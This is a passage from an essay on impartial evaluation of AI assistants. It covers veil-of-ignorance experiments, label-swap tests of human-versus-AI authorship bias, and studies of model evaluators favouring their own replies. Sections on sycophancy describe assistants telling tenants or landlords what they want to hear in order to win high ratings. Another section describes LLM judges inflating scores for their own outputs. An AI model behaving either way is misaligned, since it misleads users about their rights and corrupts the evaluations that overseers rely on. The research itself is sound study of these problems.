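In the first study, the odds of choosing to help the worst-off were 9.3 times as high behind the veil (95% confidence interval 2.7 to 37.6). Two preregistered studies, each with about 890 recruits, gave smaller and more precise estimates of 2.6 and 2.2. In one of those two studies, participants moved a figure around a virtual field and harvested the trees themselves. The ratio was 4.5 in another study, where participants knew they were playing with bots. The effect was not significant in the last study, which showed the outcomes in charts but replaced the descriptions of the principles with the labels "Principle A" and "Principle B". With only 235 recruits, that study may have been too small to detect a modest effect. Weidinger and colleagues suggest that people may need a principle in words before they reason about it morally.

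The researchers also tested whether the choices lasted. After the harvest, each participant received a new field and chose again, knowing their position. Some now stood to gain by switching principles. In the second study, 66% of those who had chosen to help the worst-off behind the veil kept to that choice against their own interest, compared with 30% of those who had known their position from the start. Among those who had chosen the largest total harvest, the corresponding figures were 29% and 33%.

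In the first study, mentions of fairness in participants' explanations of their choices accounted for 51.2% of the variation in choices behind the veil, compared with 6.5% for attitudes to risk and at most 2.5% for political orientation. Weidinger and colleagues infer that the veil works by prompting people to think about fairness, not just by making them cautious. But participants wrote their explanations after choosing and seeing the results, and someone who has just chosen to help "the most disadvantaged" is likely to mention fairness even if she chose for another reason.

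The two lines of research seem to favour different sides of the dispute between Rawls and Harsanyi. In *Redirecting Rawlsian Reasoning Toward the Greater Good*, Greene, Huang and Bazerman take their findings to support consequentialism, which judges acts by their results, whereas most of Weidinger and colleagues' participants behind the veil gave priority to the worst-off. The study designs probably explain much of the difference. In the footbridge case, the worst outcome is death under either option, so concern for the worst-off gives no reason to prefer one death to five, but the chance of being among the five is high. In the harvest game, participants had to choose between helping the worst-off and maximising the total. Weidinger and colleagues offered no compromise, though some earlier laboratory studies had found support for guaranteeing a minimum and maximising the rest.

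Both teams studied choices of policy or principle and did not ask anyone to score an AI system's replies. The results therefore support using the veil when tenants and landlords are agreeing on a scoring guide whose rules are described in words. They are much weaker evidence that a landlord who imagines a veil will score B's replies more fairly.

### Prejudices that pass through the veil

Rawls's procedure has trouble correcting the bias of the eight evaluators who all distrusted newcomers from abroad, and so approved of B's advice to demand six months' rent in advance from one such applicant. Suppose they now choose a rule for scoring such advice without knowing whether they will be tenants or landlords. They still believe that newcomers do not pay, because the veil hides their own positions but leaves their general beliefs unchanged. And if "tenant" means someone who already lives in the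 city, none of them has to consider that he might be the applicant.

Sen objects that the veil of ignorance does little to ensure scrutiny of values that everyone in a group shares, though he grants that it is very effective at making people see beyond their personal interests. He calls impartiality "closed" when only members of a fixed group take part in the assessment, and "open" when the viewpoints of people outside the group also receive adequate attention. He finds the open kind in Smith, who says that we can examine our own sentiments only by trying to view them with other people's eyes.

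For an organiser, open impartiality means consulting people outside the panel before settling a rule or a score. A recently arrived tenant could say that she has never missed a payment and that few newcomers have six months' rent available. Someone from a city that forbids such demands could describe how landlords there manage without them. Neither needs to have the final say, but the eight evaluators would have to answer their objections, and might change the score of 6 as a result.

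A follower of Rawls could add the applicant to the positions behind the veil. Rawls himself proposed a second veil, behind which representatives of different societies agree on rules between their societies. Adding the applicant would help here, since a landlord who might turn out to be her has a reason to worry about the six months' rent. But somebody has to think of adding her, and the false belief about newcomers would remain.

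Smith's spectator does not automatically escape the difficulty either. Smith noticed that standards vary, so that politeness highly esteemed in Russia would pass for rudeness at the French court. Ben-Moshe suggests that the spectator develops in two stages. A societal spectator applies a society's own standards fairly and with knowledge of the facts, while a universal spectator can also judge those standards. The universal spectator comes from refusing to limit arbitrarily who counts among "all concerned". In a slaveholding society, the societal spectator may consider only other slaveholders. Ben-Moshe's universal spectator would consider the applicant, but Sen's approach has a practical advantage because it involves asking her for her view.

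Iris Marion Young went further and called the ideal of impartiality "an idealist fiction". She argued that every point of view belongs to someone in a particular place and that people who differ in class, race, sex or age cannot fully adopt one another's. Seyla Benhabib similarly argued that supposedly universal moral theories use one group, usually white men with property or a profession, as the model of a human being. A scoring guide can have a similar problem when its "typical user" has a written lease and writes formal letters easily. B's draft letter may deserve a 6 from this user but be little help to someone who pays in cash and has no lease.

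The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that impartiality can mean being open to as many voices as possible, as Sen understands it, rather than taking a view from nowhere. The encyclopedia connects this with Miranda Fricker's work on testimonial injustice, in which hearers believe a speaker less than they should because of a prejudice about people like her. For example, a landlord might listen to a tenant describe a week without heating but not give her account a fair hearing because he assumes that tenants exaggerate.

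Young gives good reason not to trust any single evaluator to speak for everyone, but some evaluators can still be less partial than others. A landlord who has asked several tenants about the cold, and believed them, is better placed to score B's advice than one who has asked nobody. Combining people's views once they have been heard is a separate problem, for which statistical methods exist.

### Should the spectator be imaginary?

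Frazer (2016), in *Natural and Artificial Impartiality*, argues that Smith's spectator is usually an ordinary person watching a quarrel in which he has no stake and no friends, though many modern readers treat him as a figure in a thought experiment. Frazer calls the spectator's impartiality natural because the spectator has no reason to favour anyone. Impartiality is artificial when people have a reason to favour one side and must imagine themselves without it. Rawls's choosers depend on the artificial kind because they are parties to the agreement they are making.

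On this view, the organiser would first find someone who neither rents nor lets, rather than ask landlords to imagine being such a person. The organiser can also withhold information from an outsider that a landlord or tenant cannot help knowing. Frazer mentions musicians who audition behind a curtain and journals that conceal authors' names from reviewers. *Blinding to Circumvent Human Biases* also draws on Rawls's veil to look for ways to keep biasing information from decision-makers.

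Real outsiders may also help people who would otherwise have to imagine an outsider's view. Frazer cites a speed-dating experiment by Daniel Gilbert and colleagues, in which students predicted their feelings about a partner more accurately from an acquaintance's reaction than from the partner's detailed profile. By analogy, the landlord might correct his score more accurately after hearing what an uninvolved person thought of B's reply than after trying to imagine it. Frazer knew of no study that had tested this for impartial judgement.

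Outsiders can take an unexplained liking to one side, and parties to a quarrel have an incentive to present their allies as neutral. Frazer accepts both points and concludes that artificial impartiality will always have some role. Outsiders may also know too little. Smith's spectator is supposed to be well informed, but a woman who has owned her home for thirty years, though she has no stake in deposits, may not know what counts as ordinary wear. She would also not be the kind of outsider Sen wants if she shared the city's opinion of newcomers.

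It therefore seems best to start with actual outsiders and give them the facts they lack. They can then use imagination to correct for whatever partiality they still have, which should be easier to overcome than a landlord's concern for his income.

### An AI model as the spectator

If informed outsiders are hard to find, an AI model might seem a good substitute because it has no financial stake in the question. *Artificial intelligence moral agent as Adam Smith's impartial spectator* (Tomczak, 2023) proposes using such a model to aid a person's own judgement. One person meets only a limited range of circumstances, while a model can learn from the experience of a far more varied population. Someone who suspects they are biased could ask the model for a second opinion and would remain responsible for the decision.

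Tomczak has serious doubts about the proposal. A model that has learned only from one society cannot judge it from outside, and could repeat the society's prejudices back to its members and strengthen them. If the eight evaluators asked such a model about the six months' rent, they might get their own opinion of newcomers back. Smith's spectator also has to share people's feelings, and Tomczak thinks there can be no true sympathy without an understanding of emotions. Finally, even if the model explained its reasons fully, people might be unable to tell whether its judgement or their own was better justified.

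The last doubt applies to human spectators as well, since an evaluator whose neighbour disagrees with her about B's reply also has to decide whom to believe. The danger of prejudice returning with added force is more specific to AI. Neighbours differ in their blind spots, but many people may consult the same model and get answers that share one.

### Loyalty to friends

Some philosophers think that partiality in what we believe, as well as in how we act, can be part of being a good friend. Suppose a man hears that a close friend has dishonestly kept a tenant's deposit. He looks for innocent explanations and asks whether the tenant is reliable, which he would not do for a stranger. Simon Keller and Sarah Stroud hold that friendship requires something like this. Keller says that good friends sometimes form beliefs in response to each other's needs and interests, without aiming at the truth.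 Stroud says that we try harder to defeat or minimise unfavourable evidence about a friend, and end up less likely to conclude that the friend behaved badly.

If they are right, either truth is not the only standard for assessing beliefs, or being a good friend can require being less than fully rational. Troy Jollimore disputes the premise that this sort of partiality makes true beliefs less likely. A friend may know things about someone's character that a stranger doesn't.

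The case for loyalty depends on what friends owe each other, but when the same man rates B's reply to his friend's tenant, other people will rely on his score. The tenant, developers and future users all have an interest in it, and none of them has agreed to let his friendship count. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy likewise contrasts friendship with hiring and sentencing, where biases that suit friendship are deeply inappropriate. Rules that allow partiality between friends but forbid it in these roles can themselves be impartial, since people behind a veil of ignorance might well want friends who give them the benefit of the doubt but would not want a judge who gave it to the other side's friends.

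So the man should let someone else rate that reply. The daily user of A has a weaker excuse for loyalty, because it is doubtful that she owes an assistant any. But knowing that one is acting as a judge is not enough to make one impartial. According to the encyclopedia, research on implicit bias strongly suggests that people who believe they are being thoroughly impartial may be fooling themselves.

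## Measuring bias in people's judgements of AI

Evaluators may not know whether they favour a particular source, so an organiser has to test for this rather than ask them. In a label-swap test, evaluators see the same behaviour attributed to different sources, so only the label can explain any systematic difference in their scores.

### Swapping the labels on A and B

Suppose an organiser collects replies from both assistants to the same tenancy requests and removes any passage where an assistant names itself. A random half of the evaluators see the replies with their true labels, and the other half see them with the labels swapped. Their average scores are as follows.

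| | Labelled A | Labelled B | Effect of the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's replies | 5.8 | 5.2 | 0.6 |
| B's replies | 5.6 | 5.0 | 0.6 |
| Effect of the content | 0.2 | 0.2 | |

With true labels, A's replies score 5.8 and B's score 5.0, a gap of 0.8. The label accounts for 0.6 of that gap, because the name "A" raises a reply's score by that much whichever assistant wrote it. Content accounts for the other 0.2, which is how much higher A's replies score than B's under the same name. When the organiser swaps the labels, B's replies score higher, by 5.6 to 5.2.

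The same split works for any four averages. Let S(A, b) be the average score of A's replies under B's label, with the other three averages written the same way.

Label effect = ½ [S(A, a) − S(A, b) + S(B, a) − S(B, b)]

Content effect = ½ [S(A, a) − S(B, a) + S(A, b) − S(B, b)]

The two effects always add up to S(A, a) − S(B, b), the gap with true labels, because S(A, b) and S(B, a) cancel. But both effects are averages, so they can hide a label that affects A's and B's replies differently. If A's replies had scored 5.8 under A's label and 4.8 under B's, and B's replies had scored 5.2 and 5.0, the formulas would again give 0.6 and 0.2. Yet A's label would add 1 point to A's replies and only 0.2 to B's, and B's replies would score higher than A's under B's label.

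The four scores also don't show whether evaluators favour A or dislike B. To find out, the organiser needs a third group who see no labels. If this group gives A's replies 5.2 and B's replies 5.0, A's name raises scores by 0.6 and B's name has no effect. If it gives them 5.8 and 5.6, B's name lowers scores by 0.6 and A's name has no effect.

Small panels give imprecise estimates. If the difference between the scores one evaluator gives to A's and B's replies has a standard deviation of 1.2, then with 100 evaluators in each group, the 95% confidence interval would be about 0.43 to 0.77 for the label effect and 0.03 to 0.37 for the content effect. The organiser could be sure that the label matters but could barely tell whether A's replies are better.

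### When a label is evidence

A label effect is not always an error. Suppose an evaluator cannot check the legal deadline in a reply, but knows that A gave the right deadline in 95 of 100 past cases and B in 80. She has good reason to trust the deadline more when she sees A's name. Once she has looked up the statute, the name is no longer evidence about whether the deadline is right, so she is biased if she still scores it higher under A's name.

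Evaluators' expectations can distort a measurement even when they are reasonable. The organiser wants to know how good the new replies are, but evaluators who rely on A's reputation give A credit for its old ones. If an update made A worse, its scores would stay too high until the evaluators noticed. To interpret a label effect, we therefore need to know whether the label gave people relevant information that they could not see in the text, and whether they should have used that information to answer the question.

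### The same text from a person or a machine

Several research teams have run tests with the labels "human" and "AI" instead of the names of two assistants. Human evaluators who prefer work labelled "human" are favouring a supposed author who resembles them in origin.

Haverals and Martin (2025), in *The human-authorship halo*, used Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style* (1947), which retells one trivial incident in ninety-nine styles. They took thirty of the exercises in English translation and had GPT-4 write its own version of each. Then 556 people chose which passage better matched a named style, such as "Noble" or "Cockney". Some saw no authorship labels, some saw correct ones and some saw swapped ones.

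In *Human Bias in the Face of AI*, Zhu, Weissburg and colleagues (2024) ran the same three conditions on more ordinary writing. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, made 16,200 choices between human texts and texts by three AI models. They chose the more readable paragraph, the clearer and more relevant news summary, or the more persuasive argument.

The table shows how often people chose the human text. The row on literary style comes from Haverals and Martin, and the others from Zhu and colleagues. The last column is half the difference between the results with true labels and those with swapped labels, the same calculation that gives 0.6 for A and B.

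| Task | No labels | True labels | Swapped labels | Effect of the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching a literary style | 44.7% | 52.2% | 38.5% | 6.9 points |
| Readable paragraph | 48.8% | 64.8% | 31.6% | 16.6 points |
| News summary | 45.0% | 60.8% | 23.5% | 18.7 points |
| Persuasive argument | 48.9% | 63.7% | 31.6% | 16.1 points |

Without labels, people slightly preferred the AI text in all four tasks. With true labels they preferred the human text, and with swapped labels they clearly preferred the AI text. The published figures look different because the researchers calculated them differently. Haverals and Martin report the full difference between true and swapped labels, 13.7 points, as the bias. Zhu and colleagues divide the rise from 48.8% to 64.8% by the starting figure and report an increase of 32.9%.

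In the summary task, people could learn very little from the label because they had the full article and could check both summaries against it. Zhu and colleagues also found no invented facts in a sample of the AI texts. This effect is hard to see as anything but bias. Queneau's case is less clear. The human label named him as the author, and he had devised the styles that participants were trying to match, so his name was some evidence about which passage matched better. It also carried literary prestige. Haverals and Martin later tried the neutral labels "AI-authored" and "Human-authored", but only on AI evaluators.

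The larger effects in the other tasks may partly reflect who took part. Paid workers in a hurry can save effort by following the label, although Zhu and colleagues discarded answers that took less than 20 seconds. They also asked participants in the unlabelled condition to guess which text a human had written before choosing the one they preferred, which may have introduced some of the bias into the condition meant to be free of it. Haverals and Martin avoided this by not mentioning AI to the unlabelled group.

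### Favouring humans or disliking AI?

Zhang and Gosline (2023), in *Human favoritism, not AI aversion*, argue that a good opinion of human work explains the bias better than a bad opinion of AI. They had ten professional writers from a leading consulting firm and GPT-4 produce short advertisements and campaign messages. Some texts were written by a professional or GPT-4 alone, and others by one working from the other's draft. Then 1,203 people rated them. People who did not know the source gave the AI texts an average satisfaction score of 5.29 out of 7 and the human experts' texts 4.93. Telling people that a human expert had written a text raised its score by 0.09. Telling them that AI had written it lowered its score by 0.05, which was not statistically significant.

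These results support a preference for humans more firmly than they rule out a dislike of AI. The reported p-value for the AI label, 0.35, implies a 95% confidence interval from roughly −0.16 to 0.06, so the data are compatible with a penalty for AI larger than the bonus for humans. Zhang and Gosline also used only true labels, so they could not measure how a human label would affect judgements of an AI text.

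The human label in this experiment meant that an expert from a top firm had written the text, which is relevant information about an advertisement. Zhang and Gosline reply that participants in another group knew such experts had written some of the texts and did not rate the human texts higher. But that group did not know which texts the experts had written, so the comparison does not rule out that people who saw the label were giving credit for expertise.

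In a more recent experiment where expertise was irrelevant, Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026), in *Label Over Logic?*, asked 505 Americans to rate the logic of 32 comments on news stories on a scale from 1 to 5. Half of the comments contained a fallacy, such as the argument that fear of snakes had saved many lives in Nepal over the years, so people should stick to the tradition. Each participant saw either the same source for every comment or no source. In fact, people had written all the comments with help from AI.

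| Stated source | Average score for fallacious comments |
|---|---|
| Human | 3.35 |
| Human with AI assistance | 3.37 |
| AI with human assistance | 2.59 |
| AI | 2.53 |
| None | 2.40 |

Compared with no label, the human label raised scores by almost a point, but the AI label did not lower them. Participants rated sound comments about the same under every label, so a single average over all comments would have understated the effect on unsound ones, where it mattered most. An organiser should therefore break down a label effect by the quality of the reply.

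Whether an argument is fallacious does not depend on who wrote it, so the label should not have affected participants' judgements. Nahar and colleagues suggest that people read less critically when they think a human is mainly responsible. Participants in the two conditions with a mainly human source finished in about 25 minutes on average, compared with 28 in the others. It is puzzling that the group with no label gave the fallacious comments the lowest scores, since people usually assume that other people write the comments under a news story, and this group presumably did too. The explicit statement "written by human" must have mattered somehow, perhaps because it sounded like a guarantee.

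Distrust can also make people more accurate. Beck (2025), in *Improving Annotation Quality*, asked people to check answers presented as AI-generated. Participants who were more sceptical of AI judged the answers more accurately. If sceptics score A lower, an organiser should check whether they have noticed real mistakes before treating their scores as biased.

### Does it matter who is sympathising?

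Advice to a tenant who has had no heating for a week may need to be kind as well as correct, and the label on a reply can then change what it means. If a neighbour writes "That must be miserable", the tenant learns that someone feels for her, but if the same words come from assistant B, she may learn only that the system recognised her situation.

*Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (Rubin, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports nine studies with 6,282 participants. Participants described their own emotional situations and received AI-written replies, which the researchers attributed to either AI or a human. They found the supposedly human replies more empathic and supportive. The difference came mainly from replies that emphasised caring about the person and sharing their feelings. Participants who suspected, without prompting, that AI had helped with a "human"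 reply rated it lower.

In the first of these studies, participants waited 60 seconds while AI or another participant supposedly wrote to them. *Replication of Study 1a by Rubin et al. (2025, Nature Human Behaviour)* (Zhao, 2025), a student project, repeated the study with a newer model. Zhao reports the original effect as a Cohen's d of 0.34, meaning the averages were about a third of a standard deviation apart. Her own result, from 272 people, was 0.47. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one. The replication had far fewer participants than the original, so its higher figure does not show that the effect has grown.

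People who only read an exchange may judge it differently. Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht (2025), in *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans*, asked 556 people to compare replies to other people's experiences. Participants rated the AI replies as more compassionate than those of the selected humans, who in one experiment were trained crisis responders, even when they knew which replies came from AI. The review *AI-Generated Empathy* describes two opposing effects. People rate AI's wording as more empathic (the content effect), but they rate the same words as less empathic when they think AI wrote them (the label effect). When replies are labelled truthfully, the result depends on which effect is larger.

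People can also rate one source's replies higher and still choose to talk to another. *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* reports this pattern. The two responses need not be inconsistent. Someone may think an AI model's message is better written than a friend's clumsy one and still prefer to hear from the friend, because the friend's sympathy is real.

The scoring guide therefore has to specify what evaluators are rating. The text alone shows whether the reply acknowledges the tenant's discomfort, so the label should make no difference to that rating. But the source matters to whether she received sympathy, so an evaluator who gives an AI reply a lower score for sympathy is not necessarily biased.

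### Moral advice with the source hidden

In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (2024), Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues asked Americans to compare ten pairs of explanations of why an act was or was not wrong. In each pair, a university student wrote one explanation and GPT-4 wrote the other. The researchers did not mention AI until after participants had rated the explanations. The 286 participants in the final sample preferred GPT-4's explanations on almost every measure, including how virtuous and trustworthy the writer seemed.

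Blind ratings rule out bias from a text's stated source, but not from its style. GPT-4's explanations averaged 405 characters and the students' 324, even after Aharoni and colleagues had told the model to be brief. When they revealed that one explanation in each pair came from a computer, participants identified it more often than chance. A published reply, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, argues that style explains the preference for GPT-4's explanations. If so, fluent prose could have impressed participants who thought they were judging moral reasoning.

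Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026), in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, compared GPT-4's advice with that of the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah, who writes *The Ethicist*, a *New York Times* column. They took dilemmas from the column and showed GPT-4 an example of Appiah's writing before it answered, so that its style would match his. They hid the sources in a pilot study of 187 people, including academics, clergy and business students. Participants who chose between the two answers preferred GPT-4's 57% of the time, while those who rated single answers found both sources about equally useful. Meincke and colleagues also describe earlier research in which people rated GPT-4o's ethical advice above that of a representative sample of humans, and above Appiah's.

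The main experiment, with 642 people, measured how much the source of advice affected people's preferences before and after they read it. Before seeing any advice, 72.6% said they would prefer it from a human expert to an AI model such as ChatGPT. Among people who read both answers, true labels raised the share who preferred Appiah's by about 7 percentage points, from 46.3% to 53.2%.

The 19-point drop from the first figure to the second is harder to interpret. Meincke and colleagues attribute it to people seeing how good AI's advice is, but the question also changed. The first group said whom they would rather consult, while the second said which answer would be more useful to the person with the dilemma. Someone could find GPT-4's answer more useful and still prefer to consult a person. Also, before reading any advice, people can judge only by the source, so choosing a human expert may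 be sensible.

### Intentions, outcomes and blame

Labelling a reply as human or AI may also change the standard people apply to it. César Hidalgo and colleagues argue in *How Humans Judge Machines* (2021) that people tend to judge humans by their intentions and machines by their outcomes. Suppose a reply gives a tenant the wrong deadline, and she loses her claim. Evaluators may excuse the error as an honest mistake if they think a housing adviser wrote the reply, but look only at the lost claim if they think an AI did.

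This would produce a label effect even if everyone agreed about the facts. Whether the effect is a bias depends on what the score is meant to measure. A score for accuracy should be the same under both labels, because intention doesn't affect whether the deadline is correct. A score for blame could reasonably differ, because blame depends partly on intention and B may not have intentions at all.

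The tone of a reply could also affect blame. *Large language model attributes and perceived moral agency of artificial moral advisors* proposes that people are more likely to think a conversational system acts on purpose when it seems intelligent. If so, they may also blame a fluent assistant more than a clumsy one for the same wrong deadline. The organiser could test this by changing only the tone and keeping the mistake and its consequences the same.

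### Evaluators' politics

Partiality is harder to measure than a response to labels, because the organiser cannot randomly assign people to be conservatives or landlords. But the organiser can vary what people read. *Whose truth is it anyway?* (van der Velden, Loecherbach and colleagues, 2025) tested about 2,000 people in each of two countries, the Netherlands and the United States. Participants read statements by political parties, with either the party's name or "X" shown, and said what position each statement expressed. Some statements were clear, such as "Republicans say immigration should be made more difficult", and others were vague, such as the remark that many immigrants are crossing the border.

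The researchers expected people to misread parties whose politics were far from their own. They found no such effect overall in either country, even when they measured ideology in several other ways. For vague statements, the effects of distance were small and inconsistent. Under a strict rule, which counts a vague sentence as expressing no position, Dutch participants far from the party were about ten percentage points more likely to answer correctly than those close to it. Perhaps supporters filled in what they assumed their party meant. Under a more lenient rule, distance from the party made Americans about five points less accurate. The researchers preregistered only the Dutch study, publishing its plan in advance, and added the lenient rule later.

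Evaluators' politics may still affect their scores. Van der Velden and colleagues asked what a statement meant, not whether it was good. A landlord can report accurately that B's reply supports the tenant and then give it a 3 for that reason. Still, the result suggests that people with different politics can agree when asked clearly worded questions about what a reply says.

The party's name was also relevant in the vague cases. If a party has campaigned for years to restrict immigration, its remark about people crossing the border probably implies a position. Using the name to work this out is an ordinary inference, but it becomes a bias when the task is to report only what the sentence states.

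In *Measuring Perceived Slant in Large Language Models Through User Evaluations* (2025), Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall had Americans judge the political slant of AI models' answers. Both Republicans and Democrats tended to see the answers as leaning left. Partisan loyalty alone cannot easily explain a perception that both sides share. However, their agreement does not show where a neutral answer would lie, since both could be judging from the same mistaken midpoint.

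### Replies that take the evaluator's side

In some evaluations, the evaluator is also the user and has a personal interest in the answer. An assistant can then score highly by appealing to the evaluator's partiality through sycophancy, which means telling people what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or good advice.

The organiser can measure this by varying who reads a reply rather than its label. Suppose a tenant and her landlord disagree about a scratched floor, and the organiser prepares one reply that sides with her and one that sides with him. Equal numbers of tenants and landlords who are not involved in the dispute then rate both replies.

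| | Tenants' average | Landlords' average |
|---|---|---|
| Reply that sides with the tenant | 6.0 | 4.0 |
| Reply that sides with the landlord | 4.4 | 5.6 |

Evaluators give an average of 5.8 to the reply that favours their own side and 4.2 to the other, so a reply scores 1.6 points higher with the evaluators it favours. Both replies average 5.0 overall because the panel is evenly split between the two sides.

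The balance disappears when users rate the replies they receive. A sycophantic assistant supports the tenant when she asks and the landlord when he asks, so she rates it 6.0 and he rates it 5.6. If each gives an even-handed assistant 5.2, it scores lower, even though only it gave both of them the same account of their rights. Recruiting equal numbers of tenants and landlords does not help. The organiser would have to show each reply to someone on the other side, or ask the assistant about the same dispute from both positions and compare its answers.

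In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Cheng, Lee and colleagues had participants consider personal conflicts and gave them AI replies that either endorsed their conduct or did not. Participants rated the endorsing replies as better and trusted the model more, but those replies also left them surer that they were in the right and less willing to repair the relationship. High user ratings were therefore a poor guide to whether the advice had helped.

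Landlords may know what it costs to sand a floor, and tenants may know how often landlords exaggerate the cost. Nobody assigned them to their positions at random, so the 1.6 points could reflect what they know as well as what they want. The organiser can reduce the difference in knowledge by giving everyone the same invoice and photographs. An experiment can also create the interest itself, as Weidinger and colleagues did in the harvest game by assigning each participant a better or worse field.

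### Separating habit from the name

A label-swap test would catch only part of the daily user's bias towards A. It will reveal whether she adds a point when she sees A's name. But if she adds the point because A's layout is familiar, A's replies will get it under either label, and it will look like a sign of better content. She may also recognise A's layout under B's name and ignore the false label.

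Comparing assistant A's daily users with other people can't isolate the effect of habit. If daily users score A a point higher, they may have grown used to it, or they may have chosen it because it suited them from the start. To separate these explanations, researchers could recruit people who have used neither A nor a second assistant, B, and randomly assign each person to use one of them for a month. Both groups would then rate unlabelled replies from both assistants. Suppose A's score minus B's is 0.5 among people who used A and −0.1 among people who used B. Half the difference between these figures, 0.3, is the effect of habit, and half their sum, 0.2, is A's advantage once habit is balanced out.

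None of the human-or-AI experiments above had people use one assistant for weeks and then rate it against another, so they provide only indirect evidence about familiarity. Nahar and colleagues' conclusions did not change when they accounted for participants' expertise with AI, but this does not show whether experienced users responded less to the labels than beginners did. Unlike Rubin and colleagues, Zhao found no significant evidence that people rated a "human" reply lower when they suspected AI had helped with it. She wonders whether people are coming to accept such help as AI use spreads, but notes that her sample was much smaller.

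Being used to an AI can also give an evaluator real information about it. Someone who has used A for a year may know that it often leaves out exceptions to a rule, and may check for one that a new reader would miss. If A's reply does omit an exception, the reply itself justifies her lower score, and she can say what is missing. If she can only say that A's answers feel easier to follow, the organiser should time some people who have never used A as they look for the deadline in both replies.

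## When the evaluator is an AI model

Developers release new models every few weeks, and people read too slowly to judge them all. *Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) estimates that labelling five models' feedback on 366 student programs took 200 hours. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) got verdicts from Gemini 2.5 Flash for about a tenth of a cent each and from Claude Sonnet 4 for about 1.5 cents each. Developers also use such verdicts in training, so an evaluator's bias can spread to the models it scores.

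An evaluator's resemblance to the writers it judges is easier to measure when the evaluator is an AI model. To test whether a human evaluator favours similar writers, an organiser must first decide what counts as similar. With a model, the organiser knows which system wrote each reply and which company trained that system. She can also show the model the same pair of replies twice without it remembering its first answer, or replace one reply and leave everything else unchanged. Some models also let her read the probability behind a verdict, which shows whether the choice was close.

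### Self-preference and deserved preference

Self-preference is a model's tendency, when judging, to favour its own outputs more than their quality warrants. Suppose the organiser has assistant A compare its own replies with B's on 100 tenancy requests, and A picks its own in 70. A's replies may be better, but if a housing lawyer working independently prefers them in only 60 pairs, A has a net excess of 10 percentage points. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, define self-preference as this difference. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) applies the same idea to scores. It subtracts a "gold" judgement of a reply's quality from the score a model gives its own reply.

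The subtraction assumes that the independent answers are right. In one experiment that Roytburg and colleagues reproduced, those answers came from a majority vote of three other AI models. If all three overrate long replies, length will count as quality.

It also assumes that an evaluator's ordinary mistakes cancel out. The table shows three ways in which A might judge the 100 pairs.

| How A judges | Picks itself where the lawyer prefers A (60 pairs) | Picks itself where the lawyer prefers B (40 pairs) | Total | Net excess |
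|---|---|---|---|---|
| Often favours itself wrongly | 54 | 16 | 70 | +10 |
| Never misses its own better replies | 60 | 10 | 70 | +10 |
| Errs in a fifth of pairs, whoever wrote the better reply | 48 | 8 | 56 | −4 |

In the first row, A awards itself 16 pairs it did not deserve and denies itself 6 that it did. In the second, it awards itself 10 undeserved pairs and denies itself none, so the net excess is 10 in both rows. The third row shows no favouritism, yet A appears to be biased against itself because it had more deserved wins to lose than undeserved wins to gain. If the lawyer had preferred A in only 30 pairs, the same error rate would have produced a net excess of +8.

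Roytburg and colleagues therefore concentrate on cases where the evaluator's own reply is worse. If evaluator A gave a tenant the wrong deadline and assistant B gave the right one, A may not know the right deadline and may be guessing when it compares the two replies. To test this, they replace the evaluator's bad reply with an equally bad one from a different model. If A picks its own wrong deadline over B's right one 40% of the time, and assistant C's wrong deadline over B's 33% of the time, they count only the 7-point difference as self-preference.

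They applied this test to four earlier sets of experiments, covering 16 models and nine datasets. In their introduction, they attribute an average of 89.6% of the self-preference in those experiments to the evaluators' uncertainty, though they describe the same figure differently in the abstract. Half of the results lost statistical significance. The table shows their results for the Qwen 2.5 models on a set of general requests.

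| Model size (billions of parameters) | Picked its own inferior reply | Excess over another model's inferior reply |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49.8% | −0.2 points |
| 1.5 | 48.7% | −0.4 points |
| 3 | 41.4% | −2.3 points |
| 7 | 37.6% | 4.9 points |
| 14 | 24.9% | 9.2 points |
| 32 | 22.3% | 11.9 points |

The smallest model's choices were close to random. The larger ones wrongly chose their own replies less often, but self-preference explained more of their errors. This may not hold for other model families, since Soumik cites a 2026 study by Yang and colleagues that found no strong correlation between self-preference and an evaluator's capability.

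Two inferior replies may also differ in quality. The largest model's inferior replies were probably better than many of their replacements, so some of its 11.9 points may be deserved. The test can also miss a bias when C resembles A. If both give the same wrong deadline for the same reason, A may favour both replies, and the subtraction will count their shared mistake as uncertainty.

### Why might a model favour its own replies?

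An early explanation for models' preference for their own writing was that they recognise it. In 2024, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng found that models' ability to recognise their own news summaries correlated with their preference for them. This correlation does not show that recognition causes the preference, and Roytburg and colleagues point out that early studies did not separate self-preference from the quality of the text.

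In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested whether models favour their own work when there is no writing style to recognise. Ten models judged sets of story constraints that models had selected from a shared pool. The selections still contained patterns that could identify which model had made them, but self-preference disappeared when the researchers hid the source. After the researchers controlled for the quality of the selections and the severity of each evaluator, evaluators slightly favoured other models' selections. When the researchers added labels, evaluators raised the scores of selections labelled as their own and lowered those labelled as another model's, whichever model had made them.

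A label can therefore bias a model much as it biases a person. But the study does not show that models would be unaffected by their own phrasing in ordinary replies, such as advice to a tenant.

An evaluator could also favour its own replies without recognising them. A language model writes by choosing words that it rates as probable, so its own replies tend to be predictable to it. If it scores predictable text higher, it will favour its own replies and those of any model that writes similarly. Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri reported such a pattern in 2024. An organiser could test for this by having someone paraphrase A's replies without changing the advice. If A's preference for them falls, the wording contributed to it. *Beyond the Surface* also identifies style as one factor in self-preference, along with the data used in the later stages of an evaluator's training.

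Similar models may also make the same factual errors. Goel and colleagues reported in 2025 that model evaluators gave higher scores to models that tended to make the same mistakes as the evaluators. If A and C both put a tenant's deadline for challenging a deduction at 14 days when it is 28, A will mark C's wrong answer as correct, even if it is paraphrased and unlabelled, and only a check against the law will expose the error.

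### Do models favour their own family?

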